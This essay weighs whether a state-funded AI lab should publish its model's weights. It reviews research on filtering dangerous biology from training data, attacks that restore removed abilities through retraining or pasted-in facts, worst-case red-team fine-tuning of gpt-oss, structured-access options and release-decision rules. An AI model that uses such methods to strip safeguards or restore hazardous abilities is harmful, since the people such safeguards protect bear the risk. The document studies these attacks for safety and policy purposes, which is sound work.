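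A post-training method called circuit breaking initially suppressed the biology about as well as filtering did. Further training on ordinary encyclopedia text quickly undid the suppression but had no effect on the filtered models. O'Brien and colleagues then trained the filtered models on 300 million tokens of the kind of biology removed from their original training data. The models were still substantially resistant after 10,000 steps, more than ten times as many as the post-training methods had withstood.

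That is a big improvement, but an attacker could easily afford more retraining. Each attack took about 17 hours on two accelerators, which at the illustrative price of $2 an hour used earlier comes to:

17 hours × 2 accelerators × $2 = $68

O'Brien and colleagues accept that a few thousand more training steps would cost an attacker very little, but they expect good training material to be harder to get. They borrowed a deliberately harmless dataset and set of questions, which together had cost more than $200,000 to make. A dangerous equivalent would need rarer expertise. Filtering should therefore protect better against a small group of terrorists than against a state with its own biologists.

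Filtering also cannot stop a model from using facts supplied in its prompt. The filtered models answered well when the team gave them, with each question, a summary of a scientific paper that contained the answer. A user could likewise paste in the missing facts or connect the model to a search engine that finds them. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model prevented it from using supplied text in this way, but none of the defences stopped an attack that combined supplied text with retraining. The team points out that a person who can find a document can also read it without the model's help. That seems less reassuring for a frontier model, which could explain the document to a beginner or combine it with others.

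### A filter that didn't hold

Filtering worked less well for Evo 2, an open-weight model that learns from DNA sequences. Its training data left out viruses that infect humans. Scale, an AI company, worked with university and biosecurity researchers to evaluate the 7-billion-weight version on a set of tests they call BioRiskEval. Less than an hour of further training on one accelerator restored the missing ability, because the model generalised from related viruses. Even without retraining, signals in its internal activity predicted dangerous traits about as well as those in unfiltered models.

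Evo 2's filter may have been weak because a virus resembles its relatives, so a model can work out much of what it wasn't shown, whereas nobody can deduce an isolated laboratory fact from the rest of the internet. But Evo 2 wasn't good at the dangerous tasks to begin with. Its predictions of how mutations affect a virus had a correlation of only about 0.2 with the real effects, where 1 would be perfect, and Scale considers that far too low for reliable misuse. The filter may have looked weak partly because the model had little dangerous ability to remove. A public lab that trained on genetic sequences would still need to test its own filter rather than rely on results from models of ordinary text.

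### Does filtering work better in bigger models?

The planned Genesis-Science-1 would have a trillion weights, about 145 times as many as each model in *Deep Ignorance*. Two studies from 2026 also used models smaller than Genesis-Science-1, but trained them in a range of sizes to look for a trend.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights. Models this small know too little about real dangers for that knowledge to be measured, so they tried to remove medicine while keeping biology. They filtered individual tokens, which lets a useful article stay in the training data without its medical phrases. Their largest token-filtered model was as bad at predicting medical text as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing. When they filtered whole documents instead, the fraction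 was about one-thirtieth. Both methods set larger models back further. Token filtering made the models slightly worse at biology but not at unrelated subjects.

In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) found the same trend in models with up to 5 billion weights. As the models grew, the gap between filtered and unfiltered ones widened on the removed subjects and stayed small on the others. They suggest that small models improve on every subject mostly by learning how language works, while large ones depend more on what they have read about each subject.

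These results are encouraging, but they come from models far smaller than frontier models. They also mostly measure how well a model predicts text, which is only a rough guide to whether it could help with an attack. In Rathi and Radford's tests, restoring the lost ability took a smaller share of the original training in larger models. A frontier model might also work out some of what the filter removed, which such small models could hardly attempt.

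### Trying to make the model dangerous

The lab would therefore have to test its own model, including after altering it as an attacker might. OpenAI did this in 2025 before it released gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models. Developers of earlier open models had mostly reported how often the models refused harmful requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) object in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that refusal rates measure only the model as released. They wanted to know how dangerous someone else could make it.

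They imagined an attacker with skilled engineers, specialist data and at least $1 million of computing, who still couldn't train such a model from scratch. They then acted as this attacker, using the larger model, which has about 120 billion weights. They made a version that almost never refused, and tried to make it as capable as they could in biology and, separately, in hacking. They compared the results with three leading Chinese open models and with o3, a closed OpenAI model. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" danger level, which in biology means giving beginners meaningful help to create known threats.

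The biology version improved considerably, partly because it had stopped refusing. It beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four tests, did worse on the other three, and roughly matched o3 on tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit. It matched or slightly beat the best open models. The hacking version hardly improved and stayed below o3. Without hints, neither model completed any of the simulated network attacks. Wallace and colleagues concluded that a release might add a little danger in biology without significantly advancing what was possible, and OpenAI published the models.

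The comparison with other open models probably overstated the added danger, because the team didn't strengthen those models in the same way. The absolute results may be too low, because the team used fairly simple tools and limited training data. The baselines date from 2025, so the findings are weak evidence about current frontier models.

The tests also gave some evidence about training data in a larger model. For this model, OpenAI had filtered out some hazardous material and roughly halved several biology datasets. It hadn't halved them for o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability, yet the two models did about equally well in biology once neither refused. This isn't a fair test of thorough filtering, since the model could still learn from the remaining half, but it suggests that a lab can't make a model safe by removing only some of the dangerous material.

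Özcan and colleagues complain that OpenAI judged its own model by its own standards, without outside oversight. They add that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability within weeks and presented no comparable tests. A public lab could do better by paying an independent team to attack its model. Even several million dollars would be small next to the cost of training a leading model.

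No test before release can cover tools that don't exist yet. Wallace and colleagues cite research in which a model became better at hacking when software divided the task among several copies of it. Tse and colleagues want developers to test again whenever a model's tools or training change materially, but a lab can't withdraw a published model if the new test goes badly. The lab should therefore publish only if the strengthened version falls well short of the danger threshold.

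### Facts and skills

O'Brien and colleagues think filtering works on scientific knowledge because precise facts appear in only a few documents. They doubt that it works on general tendencies, such as rudeness or a willingness to help with harmful requests, because a model can pick these up almost anywhere. Other teams that filtered out toxic text sometimes got models that were easier to manipulate.

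Hacking depends more on general skills, such as reading code, running programs and keeping at a long task, than on specific facts. The same skills make a model useful to an engineer. In OpenAI's tests, most of the model's hacking failures had little to do with security and came from managing time badly, misusing tools or stopping too early. A later model that is better at office work will make fewer of these mistakes, even if nobody trains it on attacks.

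Roland and colleagues removed research papers on cybersecurity, among other subjects, from the training data, but they kept ordinary computer code. They measured the effect by how well the model predicted cybersecurity papers. A model could do badly on that measure and still be able to break into computers. To remove hacking ability, a lab would probably have to leave out so much code that the model could barely program. A frontier model with a perfect biology filter might therefore still be too good at hacking to publish.

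### A safe model or a useful one?

Keeping narrow classes of biological data out of training, as the Johns Hopkins group advised, would make a safety lab's model safer to publish but less useful for its research. A company that filters out virology loses a few customers, but a safety lab loses part of what it studies. The lab can't measure how much an advanced model would help a bioterrorist if its own model knows nothing about viruses. It also can't learn much about whether safeguards hold if the model has no dangerous knowledge to protect.

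Other safety research would lose very little. Researchers who study why a model deceives its testers, or why training on insecure code makes it malicious, don't need a model that knows about pathogens. A model that lacks knowledge of a subject can still learn to refuse questions about it. Rathi and Radford trained models to refuse medical questions, and the best filtered model did so about twice as often as the unfiltered one, without refusing many more ordinary questions.

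The lab could train two versions of the model and publish only the one trained without dual-use text. Training both from scratch would double the cost, adding hundreds of millions of dollars for a leading model. It would be cheaper to train the filtered version first, set aside a copy for release, and continue training another copy on the dual-use text. Roland and colleagues tried this and came close to the results of separate training runs, using no more computing in total than one ordinary run. Their dual-use text was only 1% of the size of the rest of their training text.

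They also developed a method that produces both versions in one training run. It adds a small module for each sensitive subject to every layer of the network. When the training software reaches a virology paper, it always adjusts the virology modules, but in their main experiment it adjusted the shared network only about half the time. Most of the specialist knowledge therefore collects in the modules, which the developer can delete before release. In a model with 800 million weights and four removable subjects, this worked about as well as training five separate models, with a fifth of the computing power.

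For a release, continuing the training of a copy has one advantage over modules: the published weights are never trained on any document that the lab has identified as dangerous. However, a lab will miss many dangerous documents among trillions of tokens. When Roland and colleagues labelled only half their data, ordinary filtering left the model about as good at the subjects it was meant to remove as an unfiltered model that had completed 85% of its training. With modules, the figure was 60%, which still shows considerable ability, although part of any such score reflects general skill with language. The researchers haven't tested either method on a frontier model, and don't know whether post-training would weaken the separation.

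Having both versions would improve the lab's research. The lab could use the private version to measure dangerous abilities, test safeguards and build systems that detect misuse. Outsiders could use the public version for most other work. The lab could also attack the public version and compare its biology abilities with the private version's, which would directly show how well the filtering withstood the attack. O'Brien and colleagues published both their filtered and unfiltered models so that others could make such comparisons. They could do this because even the unfiltered model was weaker than existing open models.

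Keeping the private version secure would matter more after the release. In Roland and colleagues' experiment, each module held about 6% as many weights as the whole model. A thief who stole one could attach it to the published network and have the complete model.

Outside scientists also couldn't use the public version to check the lab's most alarming findings, which would probably come from the private one.

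## What lies between publishing and withholding, and how could a lab choose?

A lab that keeps a version of its model private can still let outsiders use or study it, or publish something close to it. It has at least six ways to do this and can combine them. It also needs a rule for deciding when to open up further, and someone to apply it.

### Letting people in while keeping the weights

With a hosted public service, anyone can question the model while the lab watches for abuse. But most safety experiments need more than the model's answers, and users can't tell whether the lab has changed the model. Some hosts also let customers retrain the model. Thinking Machines, an American company that publishes open-weight models, runs one such service, Tinker, where customers use their own data and training code. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* claims that this captures most of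 the benefits of openness while letting the company monitor users and cut them off. The company has a product to promote, but the claim is plausible for many experiments. A host would still have to decide what to do about researchers who train a model on insecure code to see whether it turns malicious, because a filter that blocks harmful training data would block them too.

Remote white-box access gives researchers much more. The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), which the National Science Foundation funds, already offers it for open models. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) describes the software. A researcher writes code on a laptop with a free program called NNsight. The code might record the activity in one layer while the model reads a sentence, then double part of that activity to test how the answer changes. NNsight sends the code to NDIF's computers,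 which already have the model loaded. They run the code and return the results.

NDIF has no reason to stop users from copying an open model's weights, but a public lab with a private model would. A service that returns any internal number on request could hand over the weights a piece at a time. Suppose the model has a trillion weights, or 2,000 gigabytes, and the lab lets each user take away one gigabyte of results a day:

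2,000 gigabytes ÷ 1 gigabyte a day = 2,000 days, or about five and a half years

Fifty users working together could do it in 40 days. The lab would therefore have to review requests as well as limit their size. Reviewing them would slow the research and show the lab what its critics were looking for.

Some versions of the model, such as one with full knowledge of virology, may be too dangerous to offer through any networked service. Vetted researchers could study these versions in a guarded building with no outside connection, where staff check whatever leaves. They could have the same technical access as the lab's own scientists. But few people can move to another city for weeks, and officials could read the notes of anyone investigating the government.

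Özcan and colleagues suggest learning from medical databases such as UK Biobank, which give data only to trusted researchers who meet security standards. They would let credentialed researchers download some frontier models, and offer others a sandbox where they could work with a model without access to its files. Downloading weights is riskier than the comparison suggests, because one leaked copy amounts to a release to everyone, whereas a leaked medical record harms the people it describes.

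The lab could also give copies to allied governments. An ally with its own copy couldn't lose access overnight, the way Britain's AI Security Institute did in 2026, and its experts could check the lab's claims. But the public would learn only what the governments chose to tell them. Each copy would be another target for thieves, and any ally could publish the model unless the agreement forbade it. An American lab might also not know whether it was allowed to share. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) pointed out that Washington hadn't published its new framework for AI models, so it was unclear whether the framework ruled out sharing them with foreign governments.

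### Publishing a smaller model, or publishing later

*Require Frontier AI Labs To Release Small "Analog" Models* (2025) proposes requiring any lab that releases a frontier model to also publish a small "analog", distilled from the frontier model and trained with the same data and objectives. Outsiders would look for faults in the analog, and the lab would use their findings to improve the frontier model.

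A small model can't show behaviour that appears only in large ones, as some emergent misalignment seems to. A distilled model learns to give answers similar to the original's but may arrive at them differently, so findings about its internals may not hold for the original. A model that runs on a laptop is also easier to misuse in one respect, because a lone amateur can run it without a hosting company that might notice the misuse. The lab would have to test the small model for danger separately.

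A delay can give defenders a head start. On 14 August 2026, Z.AI announced that it would hold back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security holes. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that selected security partners could use the model in controlled settings in the meantime. In Z.AI's own tests, GLM-5.3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at finding known holes. A researcher quoted in eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* believed that no Chinese lab had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before. He works for Concordia AI, which later wrote a risk framework with Z.AI.

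According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.AI then published the weights under a permissive licence, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic make organisations register to use their best hacking models. Two weeks was probably too short to help much. Z.AI's public list included 2,436 security holes that its models had found in 269 open-source projects. Developers may have fixed some already, but users also have to install the fixes. By October, researchers at Epoch AI were using the published model to turn Firefox's fixes into attacks.

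A lab could instead wait until somebody else's open model has caught up. This keeps the added danger low, but the lab has to know when that has happened. CAISI finished assessing GLM-5.2 on 8 July 2026, 22 days after its release, according to NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*. The wait can also be much longer for one ability than for another. *How far behind are open models* describes a method that sets a series of scores on a test and measures how long after a closed model an open model reaches each one. Kimi K2.5 closed one gap that had been open for about 10 months, although the model as a whole was less far behind.

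If every developer waited for somebody else to publish first, nobody would publish. The policy works only while some developers don't follow it.

| Option | Safety research | Scrutiny of the state | Public access | Misuse | Rivals' gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted public service | Questions, and some retraining if the lab allows it | Anyone can question the model, but the lab can change it | Wide | The lab can watch users and cut them off | Can train on the answers |
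| Remote white-box access | Nearly every kind of experiment, for approved people | Weak, because the lab approves the users | None | Low if the lab checks what leaves | Low, but results reveal something |
| Secure site | Full access for a few visitors | Weaker still | None | Very low | Very low, unless a visitor is a spy |
| Copies for allies | Allied institutes only | Allies can check, but may keep quiet | None | Low until a copy leaks | Large if one ally is careless |
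| Smaller distilled model | Open to all, but misses what only large models do | Partial, because officials use a different model | Wide, even on laptops | Depends on the small model's abilities | Usually small |
| Release after open models catch up | Full, but late | Full, but late | Wide, but late | Little added | Little |

A lab could run a hosted service for the public and remote access for researchers, publish a small model now, and publish the full weights later. Thinking Machines recommends similar stages. Under its plan, defenders get the hosted model early, and vetted defenders can then retrain it to build protective tools. Vetted safety researchers get white-box access, and the public uses a monitored version before anyone considers publishing the weights. The company doesn't assume every model will reach the last stage.

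### What triggers a release, and who decides

Özcan and colleagues at the Centre for Future Generations would make openness depend on demonstrated safety. Under their tiers, most models could stay open. If a frontier model crossed a danger threshold but had clear scientific value, only verified researchers would get it. A model would stay private if there were no safe way to release it. AI safety institutes would develop the thresholds and tests with specialists in fields such as chemical weapons. Developers would apply them voluntarily at first, though Özcan and colleagues expect that laws may follow. They don't specify the thresholds, so two labs could claim to follow the rule and make opposite choices about similar models.

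Toh and Jain want to take the decision away from developers. Under their rule, an independent body such as a national safety institute would place each model in one of three tiers, following criteria from an international standards organisation. It would rate the model on its capability, its autonomy, the harm it could do in the fields where people use it, and its declared purpose and safety record. The highest rating decides the tier:

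tier = max(capability, autonomy, consequences, purpose and safety)

A model rated 2, 3, 1 and 2 would therefore be in tier 3, whose weights nobody may publish. Tier 1 models, for teaching, would be open, and tier 2 models, for research and development, could be open or restricted. Autonomy has its own scale, from 0 for a model that only answers prompts to 4 for one that can acquire resources or create other agents. A score of 3 or 4 pushes a model towards tier 3 even if it is otherwise unremarkable.

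This rule takes little account of what people can already download, so a lab could be forbidden to publish a model when several equally capable ones were online. The rule may also be stricter than it looks. If people can remove a model's safeguards, Toh and Jain would give it the narrowest access its tier permits or provisionally move it up a tier. People can remove the safeguards of practically any current open model, so an institute that applied the rule literally could close most of tier 2.

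In their framework from Concordia AI and Z.AI, Tse and colleagues leave the decision with the developer and sort models into green, yellow and red zones. The developer can publish a green-zone model because its risk stays acceptable even after somebody strips its safeguards or retrains it for harm. In the yellow zone the developer offers only restricted or staged access, and in the red zone it suspends the release. The zone depends on where people will run the model, who might misuse it, what a skilled attacker could make it do, and how well society could withstand the harm. A model could therefore move from yellow to green as defences improve.

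Society's defences are hard to judge because published weights become available in every country at once. A hospital that installs security fixes within a day and one that takes a year would face the same attackers, so a careful lab would have to consider the slower one.

The Manhattan Institute would instead make release the default. American AI companies have asked Congress for an antitrust exemption so that they can cooperate against theft and other security threats. In exchange, the institute would require them to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once the models pass independent risk evaluations. A public lab doesn't need an antitrust exemption, but a legislature could attach the same condition to the lab's budget. Officials would then have to justify each refusal to publish, and researchers could plan around the release dates. The lab might still meet the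 schedule with a model too weak to be of much use.

Thinking Machines' rule is to choose the most open option that the evidence supports. Before publishing its Inkling models, it tested them itself, let four outside organisations test Inkling, and trained versions that would comply with harmful requests. It concluded that the release was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open models. It admits it hasn't yet worked out what evidence should move a model from one stage to the next.

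If every developer published only models that were no more dangerous than existing ones, open models might never catch up with the best closed ones. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) warns that keeping the most capable models behind paywalls could create "digital feudalism". Its example is gpt-oss. OpenAI approved that model partly because it was less capable than the best closed models, including GPT-5, which OpenAI released two days later. This lag is a drawback of caution, although it matters less if researchers can study the closed models in other ways.

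All these rules also depend on good tests, which are rare. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met all four of the paper's proposed testing standards, and most met none.

### Who should judge a state lab?

Officials will probably withhold too much, because there will be an inquiry if somebody uses a released model in an attack, but nobody will know if blocking a release keeps a researcher from discovering an important fault. A government can also justify withholding a model that is only embarrassing by claiming that it is dangerous.

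The lab's scientists may publish too much. A popular model brings them citations and recruits and helps them justify next year's budget, while people outside the lab suffer most of the harm if someone misuses it. The scientists will also have spent years on the model, so they may find it hard to believe that it is dangerous.

The American think tank Third Way, in *Check Before Launch*, suggests having either CAISI or a new kind of private auditor evaluate companies' models. It also wants intelligence agencies involved, because they may know something that affects whether a model is safe to release. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that because there are only about five frontier labs, government assessment could be faster and more independent than a private system built from scratch.

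A government assessor would be less independent of a state lab than of a private one, because the assessor and the state lab would answer to the same government. A private or foreign assessor would be freer to disagree but wouldn't normally see classified intelligence. A panel could include both government and outside experts. Some members would need security clearance, and some could be foreign scientists. The legislature could appoint them for fixed terms, so that the ministry that funds the lab couldn't replace them after an unwelcome decision. The American board that reviewed the bird flu papers is a partial model. It published its vote and the dissenters' reasons, but it could only give advice. A panel on weights should have the power to stop a release.

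The rules should also cover what happens when the panel runs late. The Institute for Security and Technology describes a proposed framework in which CAISI must evaluate a model before release but can't block it, and the developer can go ahead if CAISI misses the deadline. This may be tolerable for a hosted model, which the company can still withdraw, but released weights can't be recalled, so an understaffed panel would end up approving dangerous models by default. The lab should have to wait, but the panel should have to explain the delay publicly. Anyone it refuses should be able to ask again after, say, six months, so that a temporary refusal doesn't become permanent without anyone deciding that it should.

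America's existing review might not cover a public lab's release. Park reports in *White House AI framework excludes open-weight models from federal security review* that the voluntary framework presented to companies on 4 August 2026 gives CAISI 30 days of early access to closed models but excludes open-weight ones. Conner wrote in October that it was still unclear which models the unpublished framework covered.

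### Three labs and a four-month lag

Suppose that open models trail the best closed ones by four months, as Epoch AI estimated in May 2026, and that three public labs each finish a model on the same day. A release brings forward the date on which the public can download a model of that ability by:

months brought forward = max(0, lag of the best open model − lag of the lab's model)

| The lab's model | Months behind the frontier | Calculation | Months brought forward |
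|---|---|---|---|
| A year behind the frontier | 12 | max(0, 4 − 12) | 0 |
| Level with the best open model | 4 | max(0, 4 − 4) | 0 |
| At the frontier | 0 | max(0, 4 − 0) | 4 |

The calculation behind the zeros, which make a release look harmless, also applies to its benefits. Researchers can already download a model as capable as either trailing lab's. A release by the frontier lab would give both researchers and criminals a four-month head start.

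The length of the lag therefore affects how much is at stake more than it affects whether to publish. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each month of early access to the frontier model's weights is worth $10 million to research and causes $5 million of expected harm. Compared with keeping the model entirely secret, a release gains:

4 × ($10 million − $5 million) = $20 million

With a two-month lag the gain would fall to $10 million, but releasing the model would still be better than keeping it secret. The result changes if the lab has another way to help researchers. If remote white-box access would provide 80% of the research value with no added harm, publishing the weights adds only the remaining $2 million a month:

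4 × ($2 million − $5 million) = −$12 million

Releasing the weights can be better than withholding them but worse than structured access. Anyone arguing for release therefore has to show what researchers would gain beyond what the best alternative offers.

Some benefits don't depend on the lag, such as the benefits of releasing training data or letting outsiders check the lab's claims about its own model. The two trailing labs could provide all of these at little added risk, so they should normally publish their weights, along with their training data unless it contains something hazardous. The frontier lab could provide much of the same benefit later, once open models had caught up.

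The four-month figure is also an average for general ability. A model trained on unusual biological data might match the best open model overall but be well ahead of it in virology. The lab should do the calculation separately for each dangerous ability and base its decision on the worst result.

### If other developers stop publishing

Hedlin (2026) notes in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that most capable open-weight models are Chinese. Much of the supply could therefore end at once if Beijing used its proposed export licences to stop such releases.

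Suppose all other developers stop publishing on the day the three labs finish. People would keep the models they already had, so the two trailing labs' models would still add nothing new. But people might be able to download the frontier lab's model years before an equivalent from anyone else, rather than four months before, so both the research benefit and the harm would be much larger.

The trailing labs' later models would start to matter too. After *t* months, the best of the old open models would be 4 + *t* months behind the advancing frontier. A lab that stayed a year behind would overtake it when:

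4 + *t* > 12, so *t* > 8

After eight months, the slowest of the three labs could publish the best open model in the world. Its staff might still think of it as a harmless follower and keep releasing models under a rule written when it was one. The lab should therefore repeat the calculation before every release. A public lab's weights would also be most valuable to researchers and to countries that can't train their own models when its model is the best open one, so a panel shouldn't refuse a release only because the risk has grown.

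### If the model could help kill large numbers of people

Now suppose that other developers are still publishing, but the frontier lab's model can give substantial help to somebody making a weapon of mass destruction. If a release created a 1 in 5,000 chance each month of an attack that killed a million people, the expected cost of publishing four months early would be:

4 × (1 ÷ 5,000) × 1,000,000 = 800 deaths

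These numbers are also invented, but they show why even a short lag matters when the possible harm is so large. Research during those months might also save lives, but researchers could do most of it through remote access or at a secure site. The lab should keep the weights private.

A lab whose model is level with the best open model has a harder decision. If its model has crossed the threshold, the open one may have too, and comparing the two would suggest that a release adds almost no danger. Tse and colleagues would still suspend the release of a model that crossed a red line, and Toh and Jain would still keep its weights private. They are right in this case, because the lab's model might become more dangerous than the open one after retraining, or be cheaper to run. Governments might also be trying to get the open model taken off hosting sites, and a new release would undermine that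 effort.

The frontier lab may also be able to influence whether somebody else publishes an equally dangerous model in four months. In 2024 the NTIA, the American telecommunications agency, recommended independent or government audits of the most capable closed models because those models indicate what open models will soon be able to do. A public lab's unpublished model could provide the same warning. Governments would then have about four months to tell other developers what to test for, tighten checks on orders for synthetic DNA, and decide whether to allow the next open model's release.
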